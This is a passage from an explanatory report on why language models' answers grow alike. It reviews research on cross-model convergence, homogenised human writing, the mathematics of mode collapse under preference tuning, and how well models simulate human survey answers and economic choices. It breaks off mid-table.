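Wright and colleagues found that newer models made more varied claims than older ones in every model family they tested except Qwen. The largest increases were in GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, found what looks like the opposite. They tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 on the Alternative Uses Task and the 100 Infinity-Chat requests, then compared answers from models that different developers released at around the same time.

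On the Alternative Uses Task, the average distance between answers (1 minus the similarity score) fell from about 0.50 for the oldest models to below 0.40 for the newest. On the Infinity-Chat requests, it fell less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times, using different models to represent each developer, and the trend was downward every time.

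The two results can both be true. Wright and colleagues measured how many different claims one model makes across 200 prompts, while Patel and colleagues measured how much two models' answers to the same prompt differ. If every model learns to mention more facts, and those facts are largely the same, each model's answers become more varied while different models' answers become more alike.

Patel and colleagues' result also depends on embeddings, so changes in format could account for some of it. They compared each model's whole list of uses as a single text, so lists that became more alike in length and layout could score as more similar even if the ideas did not change. They also took only one answer per prompt from each model.

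The census does not depend on embeddings, and its trends differ by developer. A lower score means more conventional answers.

| Model family | Early model | Intermediate model | Recent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2.06 | GPT-4.1, 1.43 | GPT-6.1 Sol, 1.24 |
| Gemini | 2.5 Pro, 2.11 | 3.1 Pro, 1.34 | 3.8 Flash, 1.20 |
| Grok | 4.20, 1.82 | 4.3, 1.44 | 4.7, 1.20 |
| Qwen | 2.5 72B, 1.98 | 3 235B, 1.25 | 3.8 2.4T, 1.20 |
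| Claude | 3 Haiku, 2.29 | Opus 4.5, 1.00 | Sonnet 5.5, 1.98 |
| DeepSeek | V3-0324, 1.61 | V3.2, 3.23 | V4 Pro, 1.81 |

GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models have become more conventional. Claude models did too until Opus 4.5. Some later Claude models moved away from the common answers, but others, such as Fable 5.1 at 1.30, stayed close to them. DeepSeek's models show no steady trend. Across all six families, newer models were slightly more conventional, but when Parikh compared only models of similar size, the overall trend was too weak to distinguish from chance.

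DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 are built on the same base model, but the other models are on average only about a third as likely to give V3.2's answers as V3-0324's. How much a model converges on the common answer therefore depends heavily on decisions developers make after the first round of likelihood training.

### What happens to people's writing

If many people write with similar models, their texts may become more alike. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had three older models (GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro) polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all written before ChatGPT's release. The rewritten texts kept their meaning, but the variance in their writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%.

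The variance fell by a statistically significant amount in ten of the twelve combinations of model, type of text and instruction in the main results. It rose in one, where Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, though this could have been due to chance.

The models' rewriting also made the texts sound more like a particular kind of writer, rather than like the average of the people who wrote them. Sourati and colleagues used classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories, to guess the traits of authors who had answered questionnaires about themselves. After rewriting, the guesses were less accurate, and the classifiers more often took the authors to be older, male and Democrats.

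Sourati and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to likelihood training, which they say inherently favours dominant patterns in language. Their experiment can't establish that, because it tested assistants that had received further training and were told to improve the text. A human copy editor who applied one house style to 1,000 stories would presumably reduce the variance too.

They also found that the writing complexity of Reddit stories, computer science abstracts and local news became less varied after ChatGPT's release. This evidence is weaker because the variance in the abstracts was already falling before the release, and in local news the amount of AI-written text did not predict the later changes.

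de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 19 studies of people who did creative work with and without AI. Work done with AI was more alike, with an average effect of about a third of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.334), according to the conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026). That is usually considered a small effect. It was stronger when the task limited which ideas would fit than when almost anything would do, and some of the studies suggest that it may persist after people stop using the AI.

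## How post-training narrows the answers

Post-training can greatly change how varied a model's answers are, as DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 illustrate. Researchers call it mode collapse when post-training leaves a model giving one or a few answers nearly every time, although many would do. They have attributed it to the people who rate answers, the training objective, and the example answers developers choose, all of which can affect the same model.

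### Why raters favour familiar text

Preference tuning starts with people comparing answers. Most theories of it use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a numerical reward, r, and assumes that

probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time, and an answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict these rewards, then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, but in theory it has the same optimum.

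Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that the reward is partly quality and partly familiarity:

r(y) = u(y) + α ln b(y)

Here u(y) is the true quality of answer y, and b(y) is its probability under the base model, used as a measure of how typical the text is. The weight α is the typicality bias. Zhang and colleagues expect it to be positive because psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have seen before and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

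They tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness separately. In 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and correctness rating, the answer more probable under a base model still tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

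To see what 0.57 means, suppose A, B and C are now three equally good metaphors, and the base model gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A's reward is higher than C's by 0.57 × ln 6, or 1.02, so raters would choose A over C 74% of the time. They would choose A over B 60% of the time.

However, one of two equally correct answers may be clearer or better organised, and clear writing may well be more probable under a base model too. Some of the estimated α could therefore reflect differences in quality. The test is good evidence that raters favour probable text when answers are equally correct, but weaker evidence that they do so when answers are equally good.

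### How a mild preference becomes near-certainty

Developers normally subtract a penalty for moving away from the model that preference tuning started with. If q(y) is the tuned model's probability for answer y, and the starting model is the base model, training tries to maximise

Σ q(y) r(y) − β KL(q, b)

The first part is the average reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best q, define another distribution:

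q*(y) = b(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of b(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to maximise then equals

β ln Z − β KL(q, q*)

Training cannot change Z, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best tuned model is q*.

Putting the biased reward into this formula gives

q*(y) ∝ b(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y)/β)

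where ∝ means "proportional to". If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, and only the base model's probabilities matter, raised to a power above 1. This is the same sharpening of whole answers that power sampling performs, but preference tuning builds it into the model.

With an α of 0.57 and a β of 0.1, the power is 6.7. The probability of A rises from 60% to about 99%, B falls from 30% to 1%, and C almost disappears. Raters choose A over B only 60% of the time, but the model trained on their choices outputs A about a hundred times as often as B.

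That calculation is only illustrative, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. The two are the same for a one-token answer. For a 100-token answer, an α of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the total, so the result depends heavily on β.

| Length of the answers | β | Power | A | B | C |
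|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, any length | none | 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 token | 0.1 | 6.7 | 99% | 1% | Below 0.001% |
| 100 tokens | 0.1 | 1.06 | 61% | 29% | 9% |
| 100 tokens | 0.01 | 1.57 | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| 100 tokens | 0.001 | 6.7 | 99% | 1% | Below 0.001% |

Typicality bias could thus explain nearly total collapse or almost none, depending on settings that differ between developers. The derivation also assumes that training reaches its optimum and starts from the base model, but preference tuning usually starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning.

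Tan and colleagues prove that in large samples from a preference-tuned model, a higher average reward goes with a *lower* average log probability under the original model. This follows from the formula for q*, in which ln q* equals ln b plus r/β minus a constant. The average of ln q* over a large sample is nearly fixed, so if the average of r/β rises, the average of ln b must fall. The theorem seems to contradict typicality bias, but both can hold because the theorem compares whole batches of text from a finished model, while typicality bias concerns the individual answers that raters compare.

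### Narrowing without biased raters

Suppose α is zero, so that raters care only about quality. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that the best tuned model can still be very narrow. Comparing two answers under q* gives

q*(1) / q*(2) = [b(1) / b(2)] × exp((r₁ − r₂)/β)

The ratio between two answers' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common setting for β. At that setting, if two answers start out equally probable and their rewards differ by 0.1, the one with the higher reward ends up more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other.

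In the three-metaphor example, suppose C's reward is 0.1 higher than the others'. Raters would choose C in 52.5% of comparisons with either of them.

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 51% | 26% | 23% |
| 0.05 | 37% | 18% | 45% |
| 0.01 | 0.03% | 0.01% | 99.96% |

With the weakest penalty, the model loses nearly all its variety, but the answer it almost always gives is the one that was *least* common in the base model. Narrowing is therefore a different effect from moving toward the consensus, even though typicality bias produces both.

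This also lets preference tuning rank a rarer answer above a more common one, which likelihood training can't do. C becomes more likely than A when its reward is higher by more than β ln 6. At a β of 0.1 that is 0.18, so raters need to choose C over A in only about 55% of comparisons. Tuning can make the model give C nearly always if C is the correct answer to a factual question and raters can recognise it, but if most raters share the misconception behind A, tuning reinforces it.

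With a typicality bias of α = 0.57, C's true quality has to be higher by about 1.2, enough for unbiased raters to choose it 77% of the time.

The result changes when all good answers earn the same reward, as they often do when an automatic check marks each answer right or wrong. The exponential factor is then 1, and tuning leaves the ratio between two correct answers unchanged. Suppose A is wrong and B and C are right. B stays three times as probable as C however small β is, so B never makes up more than 75% of the model's answers. The title of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper is too strong for this case, because the optimum collapses onto one correct answer only if the starting model already favoured it heavily. Their point is that such training does not correct the imbalance.

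They also reject the common explanation that mode collapse comes from the order of the two distributions in the KL penalty. A large language model is flexible enough to match a varied target under either order, and the target depends mainly on the rewards, the starting probabilities and β. The usual order, KL(model, reference), does penalize dropped answers only lightly, but reversing it gives a different optimum that can be just as narrow.

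GX-Chen and colleagues describe the optimum, but real training works from random samples, which can narrow a model's answers further. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that, in a simplified problem with several equally good answers and one bad one, two standard algorithms, REINFORCE and GRPO, end up giving a single answer with probability 1 if there is no KL penalty and the steps are small enough. This happens because an answer that comes up more often by chance is reinforced more often, which makes it even more likely to come up. Chance can therefore decide which of the equally good answers the model ends up giving.

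### What happens to minority preferences

Reducing variety is harmless when people want one correct answer, but it matters more when they want different things. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. A model trained only to maximise reward would always give the first answer.

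They ask that a model's answers match the raters' preferences, so that a 70–30 split among people gives a 70–30 split in the output. The KL penalty prevents this even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. With β set to 1, the tuned model's share for each of two answers is proportional to

raters' share × starting model's share

Suppose raters prefer apples to oranges by 70 to 30, and the starting model chooses apples 80% of the time. Multiplying the two shares for each fruit gives 0.56 for apples and 0.06 for oranges, so the tuned model chooses apples 90% of the time. If the starting model instead chose oranges 80% of the time, the tuned model would choose apples only 37% of the time, even though most raters prefer them. The tuned model matches the raters' 70 to 30 split only if the starting model is evenly divided and β is 1.

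When the starting model already puts almost all its probability on one of two answers, post-training leaves the other with almost none, whatever the raters prefer. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse. They sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that the models' relative probabilities for each pair were mostly close to 0 or 1, while those implied by the reward models were much more even.

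This part of the evidence is hard to apply to opinions. Xiao and colleagues point out that a text's probability falls roughly exponentially with its length, so one of two answers can look vastly more probable just because it is shorter. People can also express the same preference in thousands of ways. A model may therefore assign extremely different probabilities to two texts even if it assigns fairly similar probabilities to the views they express.

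The proof also depends on the Bradley–Terry model and on assuming that the output should mirror the split among raters. That assumption suits a simulated opinion poll better than a request for one restaurant recommendation, where most users would presumably want the best suggestion every time.

Xiao and colleagues first tried replacing the KL penalty with a reward for variety, which in theory makes the model match the raters' preferences exactly. OPT-1.3B then produced unreadable text, with a perplexity above 2,300 compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. The reward model had not been trained to score gibberish, and without the KL penalty, nothing kept OPT-1.3B's output close to ordinary language. They had to use the starting model again to identify which texts were meaningful.

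Other researchers see the penalty on KL(model, reference) as protection against collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the penalty only works against it. The two accounts use different baselines. The penalty preserves more variety than training without one, but it adds the starting model's leanings when compared with an exact match to people's preferences.

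How much variety the penalty preserves depends on the starting model and the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested six values of β on a model with 0.5 billion parameters. On the PantryPlan task, the strongest penalty kept a measure of variety at 0.93, close to the starting model's 0.91, and at least one of eight attempts succeeded on 83% of problems. On the MathIR task, the same penalty kept variety at only 0.10 and the success rate at 21%. Rehearsing correct solutions from earlier in training gave a success rate of 82% on MathIR, but with even less variety.

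### Which stage narrows answers most

These theories concern preference tuning and reinforcement learning, but supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. Some developers publish a copy of the model after each stage. Researchers can use these copies to measure when variety disappears, but they disagree about the answer.

Parikh gave such copies each of the census's 96 requests 20 times and calculated the entropy of their one-word answers. Zhang and colleagues had Tülu 3 70B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, continue poems. They measured variety as 1 minus the average similarity of the embeddings. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers per question from successive versions of Zephyr, a model built on Mistral. Liu reports how often all ten fell into one group with similar wording, and the model's average entropy per token.

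| Model and measure | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B, entropy of one-word answers (bits) | 3.19 | 1.35 | 1.15 |
| OLMo 3 7B, entropy of one-word answers (bits) | 3.04 | 1.87 | 1.49 |
| Tülu 3 8B, entropy of one-word answers (bits) | 3.92 | 2.93 | 2.88 |
| Tülu 3 70B, variety of poems | 45.4% | 20.8% | 10.8% |
| Zephyr, questions with all ten answers alike | 0.0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
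| Zephyr, entropy per token (nats) | 1.175 | 1.055 | 0.776 |

In every case, the entropy of one-word answers falls most during supervised fine-tuning. An entropy of 3.19 bits corresponds to about nine equally common answers, and 1.35 bits to between two and three. Later stages have little effect, and reinforcement learning slightly raised the entropy of Tülu 3 8B, to 3.00 bits.

Liu attributes the collapse to DPO instead. Part of the disagreement comes from counting only questions on which all ten answers match, which misses most of the loss of variety. If fine-tuning reduced a model from ten different answers per question to two, the count would stay at zero, and a small further change during DPO could then look like the whole collapse.

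But that does not explain everything, because 70% of the total drop in Zephyr's entropy per token also came at DPO. The training recipe seems to matter as well. In Liu's test of a Tülu 3 model that had been through DPO and reinforcement learning, all ten answers were alike on 0.5% of questions, compared with 28.5% for the assistant version of Qwen3-14B and 1.0% for its base version.

The task may matter too. DPO barely changed the one-word answers of Tülu 3 8B, but it halved the variety of Tülu 3 70B's poems. Raters have more to react to in a poem than in a one-word answer like "oak", so their preference for familiar writing might affect poems more. But the two models also differ in size, so this comparison can't confirm that the task made the difference.

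Another problem with all the comparisons with base models is that a base model may not answer the request, so some of its apparent variety is irrelevant or malformed output. Learning to answer lowers the entropy by removing that output, which has no value to users.

Parikh's ranking of the most common answers by probability partly avoids this. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the answer that most other models favour ranked first in 68% of categories both before and after supervised fine-tuning. Its share of the probability among the ranked answers rose from 44% to 58%, while its share of ordinary samples rose from 23% to 54%. So fine-tuning sharpens the model's existing preferences, but by less than one would infer from the samples.

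### Whether fine-tuning reveals a preference or creates it

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that the narrow answers are already latent in the base model. They tested four Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 models on the 100 open-ended requests from Infinity-Chat. For most requests, a model's answers already had an average similarity above 0.7 after supervised fine-tuning, and later stages raised it only modestly. The answers were therefore alike before preference tuning began, but Fortier and colleagues left base models out of the comparison, so we can't tell how much of the similarity came from supervised fine-tuning. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even answers with different ideas fairly often have a similarity above 0.7.

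In a second, more informative experiment, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base model of Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors in the format "[topic] is a [comparison]". None of the metaphors was about time, nostalgia, doubt, language or hope, and none used the comparisons that models favour for those topics. The tuned model wrote 100 metaphors on each of the five topics. For four of them, it clearly favoured one comparison, although nothing in the fine-tuning examples had suggested it. Its metaphors for hope were more varied.

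They next added one extra metaphor per topic to the examples and repeated the training.

| Comparison in the added metaphor | How often the tuned model used it |
|---|---|
| The model's existing favourite | 48% to 92% |
| Its sixth most common choice | 1% to 12% |
| A food it had never used | The model did not learn it |

One example added to a fine-tuning set of nearly a thousand compared time to a sandwich. When asked for a metaphor about time in exactly the same words as in that example, the model still wrote about a river in 48% of its answers. In a further test, the model did learn an implausible metaphor about time once the examples contained it five to seven times. Fortier and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one is therefore too strong as a general rule. A single example is a weak intervention, and real fine-tuning sets can repeat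 a pattern far more often.

Parikh, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) reach a similar view in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, which studies requests for random outputs. They compare post-training to crystal formation. Supervised fine-tuning fixes the model on a distribution that the base model already had, and preference tuning then settles it within that distribution.

The word "serendipity" is a possible counterexample. When Parikh asked OLMo 3.1 32B to pick a word, "serendipity" never appeared in the base model's 199 valid answers. After supervised fine-tuning it was the most common answer, at 14%, and its share then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, but some of those examples include an artificial random-word tool that most often returns "serendipity". This is only a correlation,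 and the base model may already have had the preference without showing it in its raw samples. Still, a few examples that closely match a request might matter more than how often a word appears overall.

Supervised fine-tuning is itself likelihood training, so it should make a model about as varied as its examples. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found evidence for this in stories that begin "Once upon a time". They had another model label each story's main character, location, genre and five other features, and used the entropy of the labels to measure variety. Larger base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but the assistants built on them showed the opposite trend.

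Supervised fine-tuning is not the only difference between the official assistants and the base models, so Springer and colleagues also ran their own fine-tuning. The more closely a model fitted the fine-tuning examples, the less varied its stories were, and adding more examples reduced the variety further. The researchers suggest that larger models lose more variety because they fit a narrow set of examples more closely. If so, likelihood training can make a model's answers uniform, as critics say, but the uniformity comes from a small collection of chosen answers rather than the much larger body of text the base model learned from.

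The two research groups draw different lessons for developers. If narrow examples cause the problem, more varied examples should help. Fortier and colleagues doubt this, because their model did not follow unusual examples and went back to its earlier most common answers. A direct test would fine-tune copies of the same base model on two large sets of examples, equal in quality but different in variety.

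## Whether models behave like an average person

Post-training narrows the range of a model's answers, but those answers may not be typical of people. In the earlier example of a survey whose respondents split evenly between 1 and 5 on a five-point scale, a model that always answers 3 matches only the mean. A model that picks 1 or 5 at random matches the mean and the spread, but its answer for any particular respondent is wrong half the time. Studies that compare models with people often test only one of the mean, the spread and individual answers, so a model can match people in one study but not in another.

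### Whose opinions models give

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public. They recorded the probability each model gave to each option in 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys. They then compared these probabilities with the answers of all respondents and of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over.

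For a question with N ordered options, their score is

score = 1 − W / (N − 1)

where W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average number of steps needed to turn the model's answers into the people's. In the five-point example, a model that always answers 3 is two steps away from everyone, so it scores 0.5. A model that gives all five options the same probability scores 0.80.

Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public as a whole than any model was. The base models scored between 0.77 and 0.83 against groups defined by politics or income. These scores are weak evidence that the models had learned what Americans think, since random answers can score as well on a divisive question. The differences between models are more informative than the scores themselves.

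| Group | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (tuned on human feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

After tuning, the model was further from every group, and the groups closest to it were liberals and richer people instead of moderates and poorer people. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Its answers came close to the most common view among liberals and moderates, but did not match the mean or the spread of opinion among the public.

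Santurkar and colleagues note that these groups resemble the crowdworkers OpenAI described using for an earlier model, but they can't confirm the link because OpenAI's production data are not public. When they told models to answer as a member of a particular group, the models matched that group modestly better, but they still represented some groups better than others.

Later models also match some populations better than others. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that models were closer to opinion in the United States, Canada and Chile than in Myanmar and Egypt. Asking in a country's own language improved the match in more than 82% of 240 tests. Part of the imbalance probably comes from the training corpus. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) points out that the corpus comes from people who write in public and choose what to say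 there. A model that reproduced the corpus perfectly would therefore still not represent the whole population.

### Close on the mean, too narrow in the spread

Old surveys are a doubtful test because their results may be in a model's training data. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by registering their predictions in July 2026, before residents of Baltimore and the surrounding county answered 22 new questions. They had GPT-4.1 imitate each of 1,271 people from the previous year's survey, using that person's demographic profile and answers to 258 earlier questions.

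Ranking the questions by simulated mean gave a similar order to ranking them by real mean (a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match). On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulated mean was within 0.10 of the real one for 14 of the 22 questions. Some errors were large, such as simulated residents walking a few times a week when the real ones walked a few times a month.

The model matched the spread of answers much less well. The average variance was 0.06 for the simulated residents and 0.10 for the real ones, and the model could not reliably predict which questions would divide people most. Bafna and colleagues ran it at temperature 0.3, which probably removed some variety. Guessing as accurately as possible also removes some, as with the biased coin, because a model that always gives the most likely answer for a profile makes everyone with that profile appear to agree.

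Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested how well models predict individuals' survey answers. They gave two Claude models and two Llama models the demographics of real respondents to an American survey and to the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries in their data. They compared the models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On the American questions, the models at best tied with the table. On the international ones, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table.

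The models also made demographics matter far too much. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but it explained up to 67% in the simulated answers. The share is

share explained = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups)

A model can raise this share by exaggerating the difference between groups or by making the members of each group too alike. Suppose two equally large groups have mean answers 0.2 points apart, and the variance within each is 0.66. The variance between groups is then 0.01, and the share is about 1.5%. If a model quadruples the gap to 0.8 points, the variance between groups rises to 0.16 and the share to only about 20%. The share reaches 67% only if the variance within each group also falls to 0.08.

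Chen and colleagues found that models widened the gaps between groups, by a factor of two to four in a test of which group a marketing team should target. They present this as the opposite of the common worry that models flatten minorities. The two effects probably go together, since a model that erases differences within a group makes membership of that group look decisive. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) found such flattening in four models, in studies with 3,200 participants from 16 demographic groups.

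Chen and colleagues found that a larger model did not solve either problem. Their results apply to prompts that describe a person by demographics, and richer descriptions seem to help. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, a study of attitudes to retirement, found that simulated people based on real survey answers varied more than those based on demographics alone.

### More generous than people

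Economic games test choices rather than opinions. In the dictator game, one player decides how to split a sum of money with another, who has no say. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

For *A Turing Test* (2023), Mei, Xie and colleagues had two versions of ChatGPT play six such games and take a personality test, 30 times each. They compared the results with records from 108,314 people. Most of those who played the games were students.

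ChatGPT-4's median score on each of the five personality traits fell between the 32nd and 63rd percentiles of human scores, which is fairly average. Its behaviour in economic games was less typical. In the dictator game, it always split the money equally. Many people kept all of it, which neither of the two ChatGPT versions tested ever did. In the first round of the prisoner's dilemma, 45% of people cooperated, compared with 77% for one version of ChatGPT and 92% for the other.

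ChatGPT-4 still passed their behavioural Turing test. In each round, a program draws one choice by the model and one by a random person, then picks whichever is more common among people as the more human. This test rewards a lack of variety, as Mei and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. If people choose A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, a model that always chooses A wins 40% of rounds and ties the rest. A randomly chosen person wins 27% and loses 27%. Passing therefore shows that a model's choices are common among people, but not that they vary as people's choices do.

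They also caution that they compared repeated answers from one model with single answers from many people, as much of the research on variety does. Someone who believes in fair shares might also split the money equally 30 times in a row. Such narrow answers would be unremarkable in an individual, though they are a fault when a model is used as a substitute for a population.

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?*, repeated the games with leading models from five developers. Each model cooperated in 60% to 100% of its choices in the prisoner's dilemma. Averaged over the games, the Wasserstein distance between the models' choices and people's was 20 to 24 units. Four of the five models were 4 to 13 units from each other, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was about as far from the other models as from people. The models also differed in how much risk they took. In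 a game where opening more boxes earns more money but may set off a bomb, GPT-4o opened 14 of 100 boxes on average, and Llama 3.1 405B mostly opened 50, the number with the highest expected payoff.

Models don't all share one personality, but most are more generous than people. *Rationality Check!* (2025), which used a wider set of tests, also found that models are more inclined to cooperate than people and more similar to one another than people are.

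The source of the generosity is unclear. Both game studies tested assistants, so they can't separate the effect of human text from that of post-training. No money was at stake either. Mei and colleagues asked ChatGPT how it would play, and people who write about sharing money may well sound more generous than people who have to share it.

### Simulated people who make too few mistakes

If models imitated average people, they should also reproduce average people's ignorance. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) tested how well models imitate people by simulating four classic experiments, varying the names in the prompt to create different participants. The larger models reproduced the main finding of three of them. In Stanley Milgram's study of obedience, 26 of 40 people gave what they believed were electric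 shocks up to the highest level, compared with 75 of 100 simulated participants.

In the fourth experiment, a crowd estimated quantities such as the number of bones in an adult's body. People's guesses are scattered, though the middle of the range is often close to the truth. In simulations with some newer models of the time, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, most of the simulated people gave exactly the right answer, even for the melting point of aluminium (660 °C). Aher and colleagues call this hyper-accuracy distortion. They suspect that post-training for truthfulness causes it, because the older models didn't show it.

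Models make a similar error about people's decisions. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict people's choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. They used 9,831 problems that people had already answered. They counted the gamble with the higher expected value, the sum of each payoff times its probability, as the rational choice.

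| Compared with | GPT-4o's predictions, with reasoning | People's actual choices |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value (correlation) | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| People's actual choices (correlation) | 0.61 | |

Without written reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions were noisy. They followed expected value much less closely (0.28) and also matched people's choices less well (0.48). With reasoning, larger Llama models gave more rational predictions than smaller ones. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were less rational and closer to people's actual choices.

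Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse problem, inferring what someone likes from what they choose. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with people's inferences, because people also assume that others choose rationally. A model may therefore learn from text what people believe about human behaviour better than how people actually behave. They also suggest that editors remove many mistakes before a text reaches the corpus.

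Other evidence appears to point the opposite way. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested twelve models on questions that psychologists had used to reveal human biases. On questions about beliefs, such as judging probabilities, newer and larger models were more rational. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right, while the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two. But on questions about preferences, newer and larger models answered more like humans. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical irrational answer to four of the six questions, while the older Claude 2 did so on one.

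Bini and colleagues conjecture that tuning on human feedback causes the models' human-like preferences, while more data and computing power improve their beliefs. A simpler explanation for part of this may be that many of their questions are famous and the usual human answers appear in textbooks, whereas few texts discuss the thousands of gambles that Liu and colleagues used. Neither study separates these explanations. Both tested models that are now old, and Liu and colleagues got their most rational predictions when they asked the models to reason step by step.

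### Copying a bias from a description of it

Textbooks describe biases to warn against them, but Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) propose in *Mimicry Without Understanding* that such descriptions can still spread the biases in two ways. A model may treat people's choices as evidence of a preference even when the choices don't reveal one, or it may copy behaviour that the text explicitly calls a bias.

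The test of the first process uses two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B were given examples in which people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 to 26, and so on. Anyone would prefer the larger amount, so these examples are not evidence of which currency people like. The models then chose between a lottery, with an even chance of 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas, and a guaranteed sum in one of the currencies.

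Both models took the guaranteed sum more often when it was in the currency people had chosen. Psychologists call this social proof, the assumption that something is good because others choose it. The effect was fairly large (*d* = 0.72, about three quarters of a standard deviation). It was about as strong as when people had actually accepted a smaller sum to get their favourite currency, and it shrank when following the crowd cost the model more.

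The prompt may have caused some of this. It included the statement that people "tend to treat them differently" and listed the choices as examples. A human reader might also have inferred a favourite from this, but Yechiam and Tarabeih did not ask people the question.

For the second process, they had the models read research on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. GPT-4o's choices implied a loss weight of 1.09 with no paper, 1.79 after it read the abstract of a paper reporting that people weigh losses 1.96 times as heavily, and 1.04 after it read one reporting 1.07. Qwen's weight changed much less, from 1.05 to 1.17. But the models were told to answer using only the information in the paper, so GPT-4o may just have been following that instruction.

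Another experiment left out that instruction. The models read about fictitious participants who either avoided losses or sought gains, and again imitated them. The number of participants, 43 or 10,583, made almost no difference. This supports the idea of shallow copying, but the models copied only from the prompt, so the experiments don't show that biases enter a model this way during training.

### Groups that agree too often

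In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) tested whether simulated people disagree as real people do. In the original discussions, small groups worked on the Wason task, a logic puzzle in which players decide which of four cards they must turn over to check a rule. Most people get it wrong at first. Shao replayed 100 of these discussions, replacing each person with an agent that started from that person's first answer. The agents all ran on the same DeepSeek model, in either its chat or reasoning mode.

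Only 24% of the human groups ended in full agreement, according to the raw data. That figure is too low for a fair comparison because about a fifth of the people never posted a message, so their old answers stayed on record, while the agents almost always posted. Shao therefore also ran the comparison with only the 45 human groups in which everyone had posted.

| Groups in full agreement | People | Chat mode | Reasoning mode |
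|---|---|---|---|
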